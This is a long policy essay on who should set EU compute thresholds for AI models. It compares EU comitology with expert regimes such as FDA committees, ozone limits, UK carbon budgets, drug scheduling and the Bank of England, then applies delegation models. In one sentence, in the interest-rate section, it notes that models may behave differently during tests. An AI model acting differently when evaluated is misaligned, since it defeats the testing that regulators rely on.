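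The compute threshold is in the second row because the AI Act itself contains the figure of 10^25. According to the European Commission, the Court of Justice confirmed in 2023 that an implementing act may not amend or supplement a law, even in its non-essential parts. Lawmakers could have left the number out of the Act and told the Commission to set it by implementing act. Whether the threshold is minor enough for that is debatable, since it determines which companies have extra duties.

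Member states still have some influence over delegated acts, because the Commission must consult experts from each state before it adopts one. But blocking the act afterwards in the Council requires the votes of 20 of the 27 states, representing 65% of the EU's population. A negative opinion in a committee requires only 15 states with the same share of the population. A move to comitology would therefore let governments vote earlier and block a new threshold with fewer states, but Parliament would lose its power to object.

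#### A vote on AI rules

Suppose the Commission drafts common rules that require developers of systemic-risk models to pay for independent testing, and France, Germany, Belgium and Malta refuse to support them. The other 23 member states are in favour, but these four have about 36.5% of the EU's population, just enough to prevent a positive opinion, so the result is "no opinion".

If the rules do not concern the "health or safety of humans", the Commission can then adopt them immediately. If they do, it has to amend them or go to the appeal committee, which could take up to three months. If the four states still refuse there, the Commission can adopt the rules anyway.

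Governments could argue about which case applies. The AI Act names the protection of health and safety among its purposes, and testing AI models for help with biological weapons serves that purpose, so rules on such testing would probably qualify. Purely administrative rules under the Act, such as those on the panel's travel expenses, would not, because they have nothing to do with safety. A future law could avoid this dispute by stating what "no opinion" means for each measure.

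### Where the scientists come in

Comitology committees can bind the Commission because their members represent elected governments. This makes the committees better suited to political choices than technical ones. Germany's vote represents about 160 times as many people as Malta's, which is relevant to deciding how much Europeans should give up for safety but not to judging whether a model can help someone make a virus.

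In the pesticide and GMO systems, EFSA answers the technical questions before the Commission writes its draft. The Commission can depart from EFSA's findings, subject to review by the courts, but anyone can compare the draft with them. A government that opposes a draft also has to explain at home whether it disputes the evidence or considers the risk too high.

The AI Act has a scientific panel and a government committee but does not connect them in this way. The Commission can write common rules for general-purpose models, put them to the Article 98 committee and adopt them without asking the panel. The committee does not have to wait for the panel's opinion before it votes, and governments could ignore an opinion if the panel gave one.

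The EU could fix this without giving the scientists a veto. It could require the Commission to obtain the panel's opinion before drafting technical rules, publish the opinion, and attach it to the draft that goes to the committee. Under the present voting rules, the Commission usually adopts its draft when governments are deadlocked, so the experts who influence the draft may have more effect than the officials who vote on it.

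Anyone who designs a similar committee for AI thresholds also has to decide what happens if it can't agree. Under the examination procedure, the executive's draft can usually go ahead. This favours change, which is useful if a threshold no longer covers dangerous models but risky if the executive wants to raise it under pressure from industry. Under the stricter rule for trade safeguards, the draft can't be adopted without a majority in favour, so an outdated threshold would stay in place if the committee were deadlocked. A law could let a lower threshold take effect if the committee gives no opinion, but require a positive opinion for a higher one.

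## Expert opinions that the executive must follow or answer

The EU's scientific panel and the Commission have not yet disagreed in public, but older expert bodies have often disagreed with the governments they serve. Five regimes show what happened under increasingly strict rules:

| Expert body | Subject | Effect on the executive | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA advisory committees (US) | Approval of medicines | None in law | Step 1 |
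| Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (US), Climate Change Committee (UK) | Air quality limits, carbon budgets | Must follow the advice or give public reasons | Step 3 |
| European financial supervisory authorities | Technical rules for financial firms | Must return a draft before changing it | Between steps 3 and 4 |
| Department of Health and Human Services (US) | Drugs with a risk of abuse | Cannot dispute scientific findings at first, and cannot control a drug against the department's advice | Partly step 5 |
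| Monetary Policy Committee (UK) | Interest rates | Can override only in an emergency | Step 6 |

### Advice with no legal force: US drug approvals

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell. It can ask an advisory committee of outside doctors and scientists about a difficult application. The committee usually meets in public and votes on a question the agency has written, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. FDA regulations leave the final decision to the commissioner.

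The FDA follows most of the votes anyway. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) examined 376 meetings on drugs and medical devices between 2008 and 2015, and found that the agency's final action differed from the committee's recommendation in 22% of cases. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that 62 of these decisions were stricter than the advice and 21 were more lenient. The FDA was less strict about safety measures such as new warnings. It departed from the advice in 13 of 27 such cases, and in 12 of those 13 it failed to take a safety measure within a year.

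Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, looked at 409 meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA acted in line with 262 of the 298 votes they could compare, or 88%. But when it disagreed about a new drug, it was usually more lenient than its advisers, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues had found. The results for new drugs suggest why:

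| Committee's vote | FDA agreed one year later | FDA agreed by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

(The last column leaves out eight votes that a later vote replaced.)

After one year, the FDA had followed positive and negative votes about equally often. By November 2022 it had approved nearly every drug its advisers supported, but also 20 of the drugs they opposed, or a third. The median wait for approval was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. Some companies probably used that time to collect better evidence, so not all 20 approvals overruled the committee. However, the FDA rarely asked the committee to review the new evidence.

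Evaluations of an AI committee would have the same problem. If the committee recommends a lower compute threshold and the government adopts one three years later, a study that stops after one year will count the advice as rejected.

The FDA has also asked for advice less often. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports a narrower count by the investment bank Jefferies, which found seven meetings in 2025. The agency went against the committee after three of them, or 43%, compared with 16% between 2020 and 2024. Seven meetings are too few to prove a change, since an unchanged rate of 16% would produce three or more disagreements about 9% of the time.

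In September 2025, the head of the FDA's drug centre said he was considering ending advisory committee meetings on individual drugs. The agency held no drug-related committee meeting between July 2025 and the end of April 2026, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA to end 9-month advisory committee drought* (2026). A senior official complained that such meetings were slow and costly and that some members came unprepared. But the FDA has kept its committees, and in September 2026 it began a nationwide search for new members.

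An executive that decides when to ask for advice can avoid unwelcome opinions without rejecting any. A law on AI thresholds could prevent this by requiring an opinion on a fixed date, or whenever a certain number of new models exceed the threshold.

### Follow or explain: ozone limits

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must review its national limits on common air pollutants every five years. Congress created the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) in 1977 to examine the evidence and recommend changes. If the EPA's proposal "differs in any important respect" from the committee's advice, the Clean Air Act requires the agency to explain why in both the proposal and the final rule. The advice becomes part of the record that judges consider if someone challenges the rule.

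In October 2006, all 23 members of CASAC's ozone panel recommended lowering the main health limit from 80 parts per billion (ppb) to between 60 and 70. The EPA proposed 70 to 75 the following year and chose 75 in March 2008. It agreed that 80 was unsafe but found the evidence of harm at much lower levels too uncertain. The main laboratory study at 60 ppb was small, and one of the committee's advisers called its number of data points "pitiful".

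Several states and health groups sued because they thought the limit was too weak, while Mississippi and industry groups thought it was too strict. A federal appeals court rejected both challenges to the health limit. The D.C. Circuit's *State of Mississippi v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013) distinguishes two ways for the EPA to justify a departure from CASAC's advice:

- If it disputes the science, it must give a sound scientific reason, and judges check whether the evidence supports it.
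- If it accepts the science but makes a different policy choice, it must explain that choice, and judges mainly check that it is not arbitrary.

According to Winston & Strawn's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Health-Based Ozone NAAQS* (2013), the court found that CASAC had not justified a limit of 70 with an analysis of health effects. The committee had shown that 80 was too high, and the EPA agreed, but the dispute was over whether to set the limit at 70 or 75. An AI committee could make the same mistake by showing that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP misses dangerous models without showing why 10^25 would be better than 3 × 10^25.

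The EPA did lose on a second ozone limit, which protects crops, trees and other parts of the environment. It had agreed with CASAC that adding up exposure over a whole season was the most biologically relevant measure for plants, but used the eight-hour measure from the health limit. The court sent this limit back because the EPA had not properly determined how much protection the public welfare required.

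The health limit remained at 75 for seven years. The EPA's new leadership proposed lowering it to between 60 and 70, but the White House rejected the proposal, according to Troutman Pepper's *D.C. Circuit Defers to EPA Judgment on Ozone Standard* (2013). In 2015, after new clinical studies and another recommendation of 60 to 70, the EPA chose 70. In *Murray Energy Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2019), the D.C. Circuit upheld that figure but sent the environmental limit back again.

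The EPA therefore took nine years from the panel's first recommendation to set a health limit within the panel's range, and it chose the weakest end. The duty to explain did not stop the EPA from choosing a different figure, but it forced the agency to state its reasons in a form that judges and later administrations could examine.

The EPA departed from CASAC's advice on the 2008 health limit and still won in court. CASAC's agreement is therefore not necessary for a rule to survive in court, although a lawyer at Foley Hoag once wrote that it was "both a necessary and sufficient condition", as he recalls in the firm's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026).

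For AI, a follow-or-explain duty should require the executive to say whether it rejects an expert opinion because it doubts the evidence or because it makes a different policy judgment. If the Commission rejected a recommendation to lower the 10^25 threshold, it would have to say whether it doubted the panel's evidence about smaller models or considered the burden on their developers too high. The panel could respond to doubts about its evidence, while Parliament and voters could judge the Commission's view of the burden.

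### Follow or explain: UK carbon budgets

The Climate Change Act 2008 requires the UK government to keep the country's greenhouse gas emissions within a "carbon budget" for each successive five-year period. The independent Climate Change Committee recommends a level for each budget. Ministers who want a different level must publish their reasons, and Parliament must approve the budget.

| Carbon budget | Period | Limit in million tonnes of CO2 equivalent |
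|---|---|---|
| First | 2008–2012 | 3,018 |
| Second | 2013–2017 | 2,782 |
| Third | 2018–2022 | 2,544 |
| Fourth | 2023–2027 | 1,950 |
| Fifth | 2028–2032 | 1,725 |
| Sixth | 2033–2037 | 965 |
| Seventh | 2038–2042 | 535 |

The drop from the fifth budget to the sixth is even steeper than it looks, because the first five excluded international aviation and shipping, as Carbon Brief's *How UK’s seventh carbon budget will deliver '£865bn’ in economic benefits* notes.

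Governments have set all seven budgets at or very close to the recommended level. For the seventh, the committee advised 535 million tonnes in February 2025. A parliamentary committee examined and supported the advice in March 2026, according to ekavc's timeline in *Thinking through the UK’s seventh carbon budget*. The government proposed the same figure on 2 June, and the House of Commons approved it on 24 June by 238 votes to 94 (CIBSE Journal's *MPs approve new target to cut carbon by 87% by 2042*), ahead of the legal deadline of 30 June.

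The process took 16 months, which is acceptable for a limit that takes effect in 2038, but an AI threshold could be out of date before such a process ended. The fixed deadline is still worth copying because it prevents ministers from postponing a decision indefinitely.

This is a much better record of agreement than CASAC's, but the committee may not be the only reason. Ministers and Parliament have already committed the country to net zero emissions by 2050, which limits how far a budget can reasonably differ from the advice. The committee must also consider costs and economic effects, so its figure already includes some compromises that ministers would otherwise make. The Environmental Audit Committee reports that the advisers described 535 million tonnes as ambitious but deliverable.

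Advice that names a single figure also constrains the executive more than advice that gives a range. The Climate Change Committee recommends a single figure, so ministers have to explain any other choice. CASAC gave a range, so the EPA could set the ozone standard at 70 parts per billion in 2015 without departing from the advice. An AI committee that recommended "between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP" would leave the executive free to choose either end, although the higher figure might cover only half as many models.

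### Drafts the executive must return before changing: EU financial rules

The EU has three financial supervisory authorities, one each for banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets. The heads of national supervisors sit on their boards, so the authorities combine technical expertise with national representation. When a financial law calls for regulatory technical standards, the authorities draft them and the Commission adopts them as delegated acts. The authorities' founding regulations limit these standards to technical matters and exclude strategic decisions and policy choices.

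The procedure limits how the Commission can change a draft:

1. The authorities normally consult the public and then submit the draft.
2. The Commission has three months to decide whether to adopt it. If it wants changes, it must send the draft back with reasons.
3. The authorities have six weeks to submit a revised draft as a formal opinion.
4. If they do not, or if the revision does not make the changes the Commission wanted, the Commission can adopt the standard with its own amendments or reject it.
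5. The European Parliament or the Council can object to the adopted standard.

The experts therefore write the first version and can defend it, but the Commission can eventually impose its own text. This is stronger than a duty to follow or explain, because the Commission must negotiate before departing from the draft. It is weaker than step 4 on the scale, where the executive can never substitute its own wording.

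A dispute over banks' computer services shows how the procedure works. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) required the authorities to specify what financial firms must check when a technology supplier subcontracts important services. They submitted their draft on 17 July 2024. The Commission rejected it on 21 January 2025, according to European Pensions' *ESAs accept EC’s rejection of draft DORA RTS on subcontracting*. That was 188 days later, about twice the normal time limit, and four days after DORA began to apply.

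The Commission objected mainly to Article 5 of the draft, which would have required contracts that let a financial firm monitor the whole chain of subcontractors and see the agreements between them and the supplier (Linklaters' *Commission rejects DORA subcontracting rules*). In a letter quoted in Dillon Eustace's *The European Commission rejects the RTS on Subcontracting under DORA*, the Commission said that monitoring the chain was outside the mandate DORA had given the authorities. It did not argue that the requirement was technically unsound.

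The authorities had until 4 March to resubmit the draft (Mondaq, *Back to the drawing board*, 2025). They accepted the changes and urged the Commission to adopt the standard without further delay, which it did later that month.

The authorities resisted in another case, under a similar procedure for implementing standards. In September 2024 the Commission rejected their draft on the registers that firms keep of their technology suppliers. The authorities wanted one type of identification code for suppliers, while the Commission wanted to allow a second. They warned that a second code would add cost and complexity, but the Commission adopted a version that allowed both.

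An AI committee that drafts rules for counting training compute could face the same kind of dispute. Suppose its mandate covers only which operations to count, but its draft also requires developers to keep records of every experiment for five years. The executive could remove that requirement as outside the mandate, even if every expert considered it necessary. A legislature that wants experts to decide how developers prove their figures, as well as how they calculate them, should say so in the law.

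### Binding findings within a political decision: US drug control

The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs with a risk of abuse into five schedules, of which Schedule I is the strictest. The Attorney General chooses the schedule and usually delegates the task to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), but must first ask the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for a scientific and medical evaluation and a recommendation.

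Under the Act, these recommendations "shall be binding on the Attorney General as to such scientific and medical matters". HHS can also block the Attorney General from controlling a drug by recommending against it, but it cannot force the Attorney General to control one.

Congress chose this division deliberately. The Senate's version of the bill required the Attorney General only to obtain "advice" from the health department. Health officials, scientists and members of the House objected that such decisions needed scientific and medical expertise, and the House strengthened the wording.

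#### The marijuana dispute

Marijuana has been in Schedule I since 1970, and a drug can stay there only if it has no "currently accepted medical use". From 1992 the DEA applied a strict test that relied heavily on clinical trials, and it rejected several petitions to move marijuana to another schedule.

President Biden asked for a review of marijuana's scheduling in October 2022, and ten months later HHS recommended moving it to Schedule III. HHS proposed a different test, based on whether medical practitioners had widespread experience with a drug under state programmes and whether some credible scientific support existed for its use. By then 38 states had legalised medical marijuana.

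The DEA and HHS disagreed about the test and about how long HHS's findings were binding, so the Attorney General asked the Justice Department's own legal advisers. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Questions Related to the Potential Rescheduling of Marijuana* (2024) gave each side part of what it wanted:

- The DEA's test was too narrow, and HHS's test was enough to establish an accepted medical use.
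- HHS's overall conclusion that marijuana had an accepted medical use did not bind the DEA, because it was not a purely scientific or medical judgement.
- The scientific and medical findings behind that conclusion were binding, but only until the DEA formally proposed a rule. After that, the DEA had to give them "significant deference" and could not assess the evidence from scratch.

The time limit follows from another part of the Act, which requires a formal hearing before a decision on a drug's schedule and lets anyone taking part submit evidence. The Office of Legal Counsel reasoned that the DEA could not decide on the whole record if it had to ignore evidence that contradicted HHS. It called the question close because the Act does not say when HHS's findings stop being binding.

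Law professor Mason Marks argues that the findings should bind the DEA throughout the process (*Who Is Really in Charge of Drug Scheduling?*, The Regulatory Review, 2026). His reading better fits Congress's purpose in 1970, but the Justice Department's reading gives more meaning to the hearing, which would otherwise be of little use to anyone with new scientific evidence.

The opinion binds the executive branch in practice, but not the courts. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the doctrine that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. A judge could therefore adopt Marks's view, or give HHS's findings even less weight than the Justice Department did.

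#### Events after the opinion

In May 2024 the Justice Department proposed moving marijuana to Schedule III. The Attorney General signed the proposal, although the DEA's administrator normally signs such documents, according to *Reading Tea Leaves on Marijuana* (2024). A hearing was due to begin on 21 January 2025 (Pennington (2025), in *Motion to Disqualify*) but did not begin that day. In December 2025, more than two years after HHS's recommendation, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to complete the process as quickly as possible.

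Binding findings thus did not produce a quick decision. They settled some facts, but the executive still controlled the timetable.

A law on AI could use a similar division while avoiding the uncertainty about new evidence. Suppose an expert panel finds that a model raises amateurs' success at a dangerous laboratory task from 5% to 15%. The executive must accept these figures when it proposes a threshold, but it may decide that the risk is tolerable. The developer then submits a larger trial in which the success rate rose only to 7%. Under Marks's reading, the executive would have to ignore the new trial, while under the Justice Department's, the executive would have to weigh it without the panel. It would be better to send the new trial to the panel and require a revised finding within, say, 30 days, so that the experts still decide what the evidence shows and the executive still has to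 consider anything new.

### Decision by experts: UK interest rates

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates rather than advising the government on them. The *Bank of England Act 1998* gives the Bank the objective of keeping prices stable and, subject to that, supporting the government's economic policy. The Treasury defines price stability, currently as inflation of 2% a year, and the committee's experts choose the interest rate most likely to meet that target.

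The committee has nine members. Under the original Act, these were the Governor and two deputies, two members whom the Bank appointed after consulting the Chancellor of the Exchequer (the finance minister), and four whom the Chancellor appointed for their knowledge and experience. According to the Bank of England, a Treasury official may attend and speak but not vote.

A close vote has the same legal effect as a unanimous one. In August 2025, four members wanted to keep the main interest rate at 4.25%, four wanted to cut it to 4%, and one wanted 3.75%. No option had a majority, so the committee held a second vote for the first time in its history. The member who had wanted 3.75% then supported 4%, and that became the new rate without the government's approval.

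The Treasury has a reserve power to give the Bank directions on monetary policy by order. It must first consult the Governor and be satisfied that "extreme economic circumstances" and the public interest require the directions. It must then lay the order before Parliament, and the order lapses unless both Houses approve it within 28 days (*Part II Monetary Policy* (1998)). *Executive Override of Central Banks* (2020) distinguishes this from the Treasury's general power to direct the Bank in the public interest, which since 1998 has not covered monetary policy.

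The Treasury has never used the reserve power, even when inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022. This suggests that an override can exist without undermining a committee's independence, at least if ministers have to use it openly and win a vote in Parliament. But members may take care not to provoke ministers, so the lack of overrides does not prove that the committee ignores ministers' wishes.

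A similar design for AI would need a goal that the committee could measure. Suppose a legislature requires the compute threshold to cover at least 95% of models that can carry out a defined set of serious cyberattacks. Testers find 40 such models. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers 39 of them, or 97.5%, while 10^26 covers only 28, or 70%. The committee would have to choose 10^25 over 10^26, even if companies or ministers preferred the higher threshold.

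The comparison with interest rates is imperfect. The UK publishes inflation figures every month, so everyone can see whether the interest-rate committee is missing its target. Nobody can count dangerous AI models as reliably, especially if developers keep some of them private or the models behave differently during tests. An AI committee that chose the tests could also make its own threshold look successful, so the legislature would need someone else to check the results.

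### Why agreement is weak evidence of influence

An executive and its expert advisers may reach the same view independently, so the FDA's 88% rate of agreement with its advisers doesn't prove that the advisers have much influence.

Suppose an AI authority receives 100 expert opinions on whether particular models should have extra duties. In 88 cases, the evidence is clear and the authority has already reached the same conclusion as the experts. In the other 12, it disagrees and ignores them. The agreement rate is 88%, even though the opinions did not change any of the authority's decisions.

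A simple formula shows how much depends on what the executive would have done without the advice:

agreement rate = s + (1 − s) × p

Here s is the share of cases in which the executive already agreed with the experts, and p is the share of the remaining cases in which their advice changed its decision. The same agreement rate of 88% is compatible with very different values of p:

| Cases in which the executive already agreed (s) | Disagreements in which the experts prevailed (p) |
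|---|---|
| 88% | 0% |
| 80% | 40% |
| 60% | 70% |

The studies of the FDA measure the agreement rate but not s, so they cannot show which row is closest to the truth. Zhang and colleagues found that the agency was more likely to depart from the advice when the committee was divided. One would expect this if easy cases accounted for much of the agreement, but also if a united committee were more persuasive.

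The formula assumes that experts write their opinions without considering what the executive wants, but they may prefer to give advice that has a chance of being accepted. For example, a panel might believe that a compute threshold should fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP but expect the minister to reject that. If it recommends 5 × 10^25 instead and the minister agrees, the public record will show complete agreement, even though the minister influenced the panel at least as much as the reverse.

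A committee can also influence an executive before it sees a proposal. The executive may drop the proposal first, as with the Commission's drafts in comitology, and the agreement rate does not capture this effect.

Daval and colleagues also raise the possibility that the FDA organises committees to favour the decision it wants. The agency has some opportunity to do so, since temporary members made up half of the participants at the 88 meetings examined in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*. These members often bring expertise on a particular disease, so their presence is not evidence of manipulation. Their recommendations matched the agency's decisions 87.5% of the time, against 80.7% for permanent members, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

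Counting agreements and disagreements also misses partial success. The EPA's 2008 ozone limit of 75 ppb counts as a departure from CASAC's advice, but it was halfway between the old limit of 80 and the committee's maximum of 70. The committee may not have caused the change, though, because the EPA had its own reasons to consider 80 unsafe.

Cases where the executive had already taken a position are more informative. For decades the DEA rejected petitions to reschedule marijuana, but the Justice Department then proposed the schedule that HHS had recommended. HHS's findings probably contributed to this change, but the department was also under pressure from the president, who had asked for the review.

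A government could make its AI committee much easier to judge by recording a provisional decision before it receives the experts' opinion. If the government planned to keep a threshold at 10^26 FLOP, was advised to choose 10^25 and then adopted 3 × 10^25, outsiders could see how far it had moved and read its reasons. The government should give the provisional figure to an independent auditor and publish it only after the opinion, so that the experts cannot adjust their advice to match the figure.

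## When an expert opinion should bind

How often governments and experts have agreed in the past reveals little about the experts' influence, so a legislature cannot choose a committee's powers by copying the regime with the best record. It has to work out how experts, companies and ministers would behave under each rule. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, usually by modelling a manager who must decide whether to let a better-informed employee choose. In these models, giving experts real power is the better option more often than one might expect, provided that the law limits the experts' choices in advance.

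### Reasons to bind the executive

Suppose a government promises to lower its compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP if tests show that smaller models help amateurs carry out cyberattacks. A year later tests show that they do, but an election is near and three large developers threaten to move jobs abroad. The government now has short-term reasons to break its promise. Developers can foresee this, so they have more reason to lobby than to prepare for the lower threshold. The promise would be much easier to believe if a committee could lower the threshold itself.

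The best-known version of this argument concerns central banks. Governments are tempted to promise low inflation and then allow more of it. As Alesina and Tabellini (2007) recount in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, Kenneth Rogoff argued in 1985 that society would be better off with an independent central banker who particularly dislikes inflation and whom politicians cannot control after the appointment. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone applied similar reasoning to regulatory agencies in the 1990s. But Alesina and Tabellini point out that governments face the same temptation in tax policy, and countries almost never hand tax policy to independent experts. A government's need to keep its promises therefore does not by itself justify binding power.

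A developer that starts a training run in January also needs to know which threshold will apply when the run ends. A committee can provide this certainty if it applies a published formula, but not if it decides by five-to-four votes and its members change every year. Predictability is therefore mainly a reason to publish a formula. An executive could publish one too, but could abandon it more easily than a committee could.

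A third argument is that experts work harder when their work affects the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a principal and an agent who each decide how much effort to put into finding out which option is best. A principal with the final say picks the option she prefers if she learns enough, and accepts the agent's proposal if she learns nothing.

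For an expert committee, the benefit of becoming informed is

- (1 − E) × v if the executive can overrule the experts;
- (1 − kE) × v if it cannot.

Here v is the value the experts place on getting their preferred threshold, E is the probability that the executive learns enough to choose for itself, and k is the share of v the experts still receive when the executive gets its way. If E is 50% and k is 60%, the benefit is 0.5v when the experts' opinion is advisory and 0.7v when it is binding, which is 40% more. The executive also investigates less when it can't overrule the experts, which further increases the experts' incentive to investigate.

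This matters for a body like the EU's scientific panel, whose members receive no pay for work they start on their own initiative.

Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. An executive that knows very little about AI will usually accept what its experts propose, even if their opinion is legally only advisory. Making the opinion binding therefore matters most when the executive knows enough to overrule the experts and often wants to.

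Binding power can also make experts lazier. If they already know of an option that suits them and harms the principal, they may choose it without investigating. Aghion and Tirole would solve this by excluding that option beforehand or allowing a veto. For instance, a committee whose members would prefer a very low threshold whatever the evidence should not have the power to choose one.

### Reasons to leave the decision with the executive

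A threshold distributes costs and risks, and even a small change can help one company and hurt its rival. If a national favourite trains its models with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and a competitor uses 6 × 10^25, a threshold of 5 × 10^25 covers only the competitor.

In Alesina and Tabellini's model, an appointed official wants to appear as able as possible to professional peers, because this helps the official's career, while a politician only wants to do well enough to win re-election. The official therefore works harder than the politician at tasks where ability varies a lot from person to person, because good results are then stronger evidence of ability. Highly technical tasks are usually of this kind.

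The comparison is less clear for redistribution. A politician dividing a cake among three voters gives half to each of two and nothing to the third, because two votes are enough to win. An official legally required to divide the cake equally serves the voters better. But if nobody can define "equally", or make the official comply, the result may be arbitrary, and voters who dislike risk may prefer the politician.

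Alesina and Tabellini found that politicians are the better choice when a policy must fit with many others or when the losers need compensation, and that unelected officials are better when vested interests have a lot at stake. Both findings apply to AI thresholds. A few very large companies have a great deal to gain from a favourable threshold, which is a reason to use experts. But if a lower threshold would bankrupt small developers, a government could compensate them by paying for their testing, which an expert committee could not do.

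Their model of an official also fits a central bank governor better than one of 60 part-time advisers. Outsiders can hardly tell which member of a large panel did good work. If a legislature wants concern for professional reputation to keep members of a binding committee in check, it should make the committee small and publish each member's votes.

Experts can also share a bias. Averaging the estimates of nine experts typically cuts the error to a third of a single expert's if their errors are independent, but it doesn't remove a bias they all have. Shared bias is a realistic danger in a young field, where many specialists have worked for the same few companies and many others chose the subject because they feared a catastrophe.

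The executive may know things the experts do not. An intelligence service may have learned that criminals have stolen a particular model, or that a foreign government is using one to attack power stations. Some of this information can go to experts with security clearance, but probably not to all of them.

### A model of advice and delegation

The standard economic model for comparing these considerations comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). Its simplest version needs only two quantities and a measure of loss. We can apply the model to compute by placing thresholds from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

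- θ (theta) is the right threshold from the executive's point of view. The experts know it. The executive knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.
- b is the experts' bias. They would like the threshold to be θ + b. A bias of 0.1 means they want it about 26% higher than the executive would if it knew what they know, and a bias of 0.3 means about twice as high.
- The cost to the executive is the square of the distance between θ and the threshold that actually applies. An error of 0.2 therefore costs 0.04, four times as much as an error of 0.1.

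Experts might instead want a lower threshold than the executive does. The results are then the same in mirror image.

#### Why advice loses information

If the experts simply told the executive what θ is, their precise figures would soon become uninformative. Experts who knew that θ was 0.4 would report 0.5 if the executive believed them, because 0.5 is the threshold they want. The executive would learn to subtract 0.1, and the experts would respond by adding another 0.1.

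Sobel and Crawford proved that experts can still credibly say which of several broad ranges contains θ. With a bias of 0.1, there are at most two ranges, below 0.3 and above 0.3. The executive chooses the middle of whichever range the experts name, so the threshold is either 0.15 or 0.65. If θ is exactly 0.3, the experts want 0.4, which is halfway between these two thresholds, so they have no preference. If θ is lower they prefer 0.15, and if it is higher they prefer 0.65, so they have no reason to lie.

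The experts know exactly what the right threshold is but can credibly say only whether it is below or above 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The executive then sets the threshold at about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP if they say below, or 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP if they say above.

The largest possible number of ranges, N, is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. With N ranges, the average cost of relying on advice is

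1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first part is the uncertainty that would remain if all the ranges were equally wide. The second part arises because the experts' bias makes some ranges wider than others. For b = 0.1, N is 2 and the average loss is 1/48 + 0.01, or about 0.031. For b = 0.3, N is 1, so the experts can't credibly say anything. The executive then always chooses 0.5, and the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

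#### Letting the experts decide

If the experts set the threshold themselves, they always choose θ + b, so the loss is always b². For a bias of 0.1 that is 0.010, about a third of the loss under advice. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) shows that a principal does better by delegating the decision than by asking for advice, unless the conflict of interest is large compared with her uncertainty. An executive who only takes advice keeps the experts' small, constant bias out of the threshold but loses most of their knowledge, all of which delegation uses.

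In this version of the model, advice is better than delegation only when b exceeds about 0.29. At that level the advice contains no information, and the executive does better only because it ignores the experts. With b = 0.3, for example, the executive's loss is 0.090 under delegation and 0.083 under advice.

A compromise does better than both. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) proved in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that the best binding rule lets the informed party, here the experts, choose freely up to a ceiling of 1 − b, which reduces the average loss to b² − 4b³/3. The ceiling has no effect while θ is below 1 − 2b. Above that point, it stops the experts from going as high as they would like, and errors are never larger than b in either direction.

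The table gives the average cost of each arrangement, with the typical error in brackets as a ratio. For example, "1.5 times" means the threshold is typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.5.

| Arrangement | Bias b = 0.1 | Bias b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | 0.031 (1.5 times) | 0.083 (1.9 times) |
| Best possible non-binding procedure | 0.030 (1.5 times) | 0.070 (1.8 times) |
| Experts decide freely | 0.010 (1.3 times) | 0.090 (2.0 times) |
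| Experts decide up to a ceiling of 1 − b | 0.0087 (1.2 times) | 0.054 (1.7 times) |

The ceiling is 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP for a bias of 0.1 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP for a bias of 0.3, so experts with a larger bias still get some power, but over a narrower range. Once the bias reaches 0.5, meaning the experts want a threshold more than three times too high, the best rule is to fix the threshold at the midpoint without consulting them.

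Goltsman and colleagues showed that at a bias of 0.1, two rounds of direct talks between the experts and the executive are enough to reach the figure in the second row. At 0.3, reaching it requires a neutral mediator who receives the experts' report and sometimes deliberately distorts it. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) explain in *Noisy talk* why such errors can help. They weaken the connection between what experts say and what the decision-maker does, so experts gain less by exaggerating and reveal more. A government could hardly publish expert reports with random mistakes in them, but the second row shows that even the best-designed advice does worse than binding power with a ceiling.

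Dessein found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal (here, the executive) worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Experts who expect a veto have a reason to propose whatever the executive will accept, so the executive learns less from their proposal about what they know. A ceiling fixed in advance avoids this problem because any choice the experts make below it is final.

### Where the assumptions fail

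#### Evidence that others can check

The experts in the model can lie without anyone noticing. Other models assume that experts can withhold evidence but can't falsify it, an approach that Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces to 1981 work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. Withholding evidence then looks suspicious. If a panel that wants a high threshold publishes test results for every AI model except the five smallest, the executive can assume that those five did badly. Experts who expect this may as well publish everything.

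An executive that can check all the evidence loses almost nothing by treating the experts' opinion as advisory, and it can avoid their bias entirely. This is a strong argument against making expert opinions binding on questions that public data can answer, such as how well compute predicts test scores.

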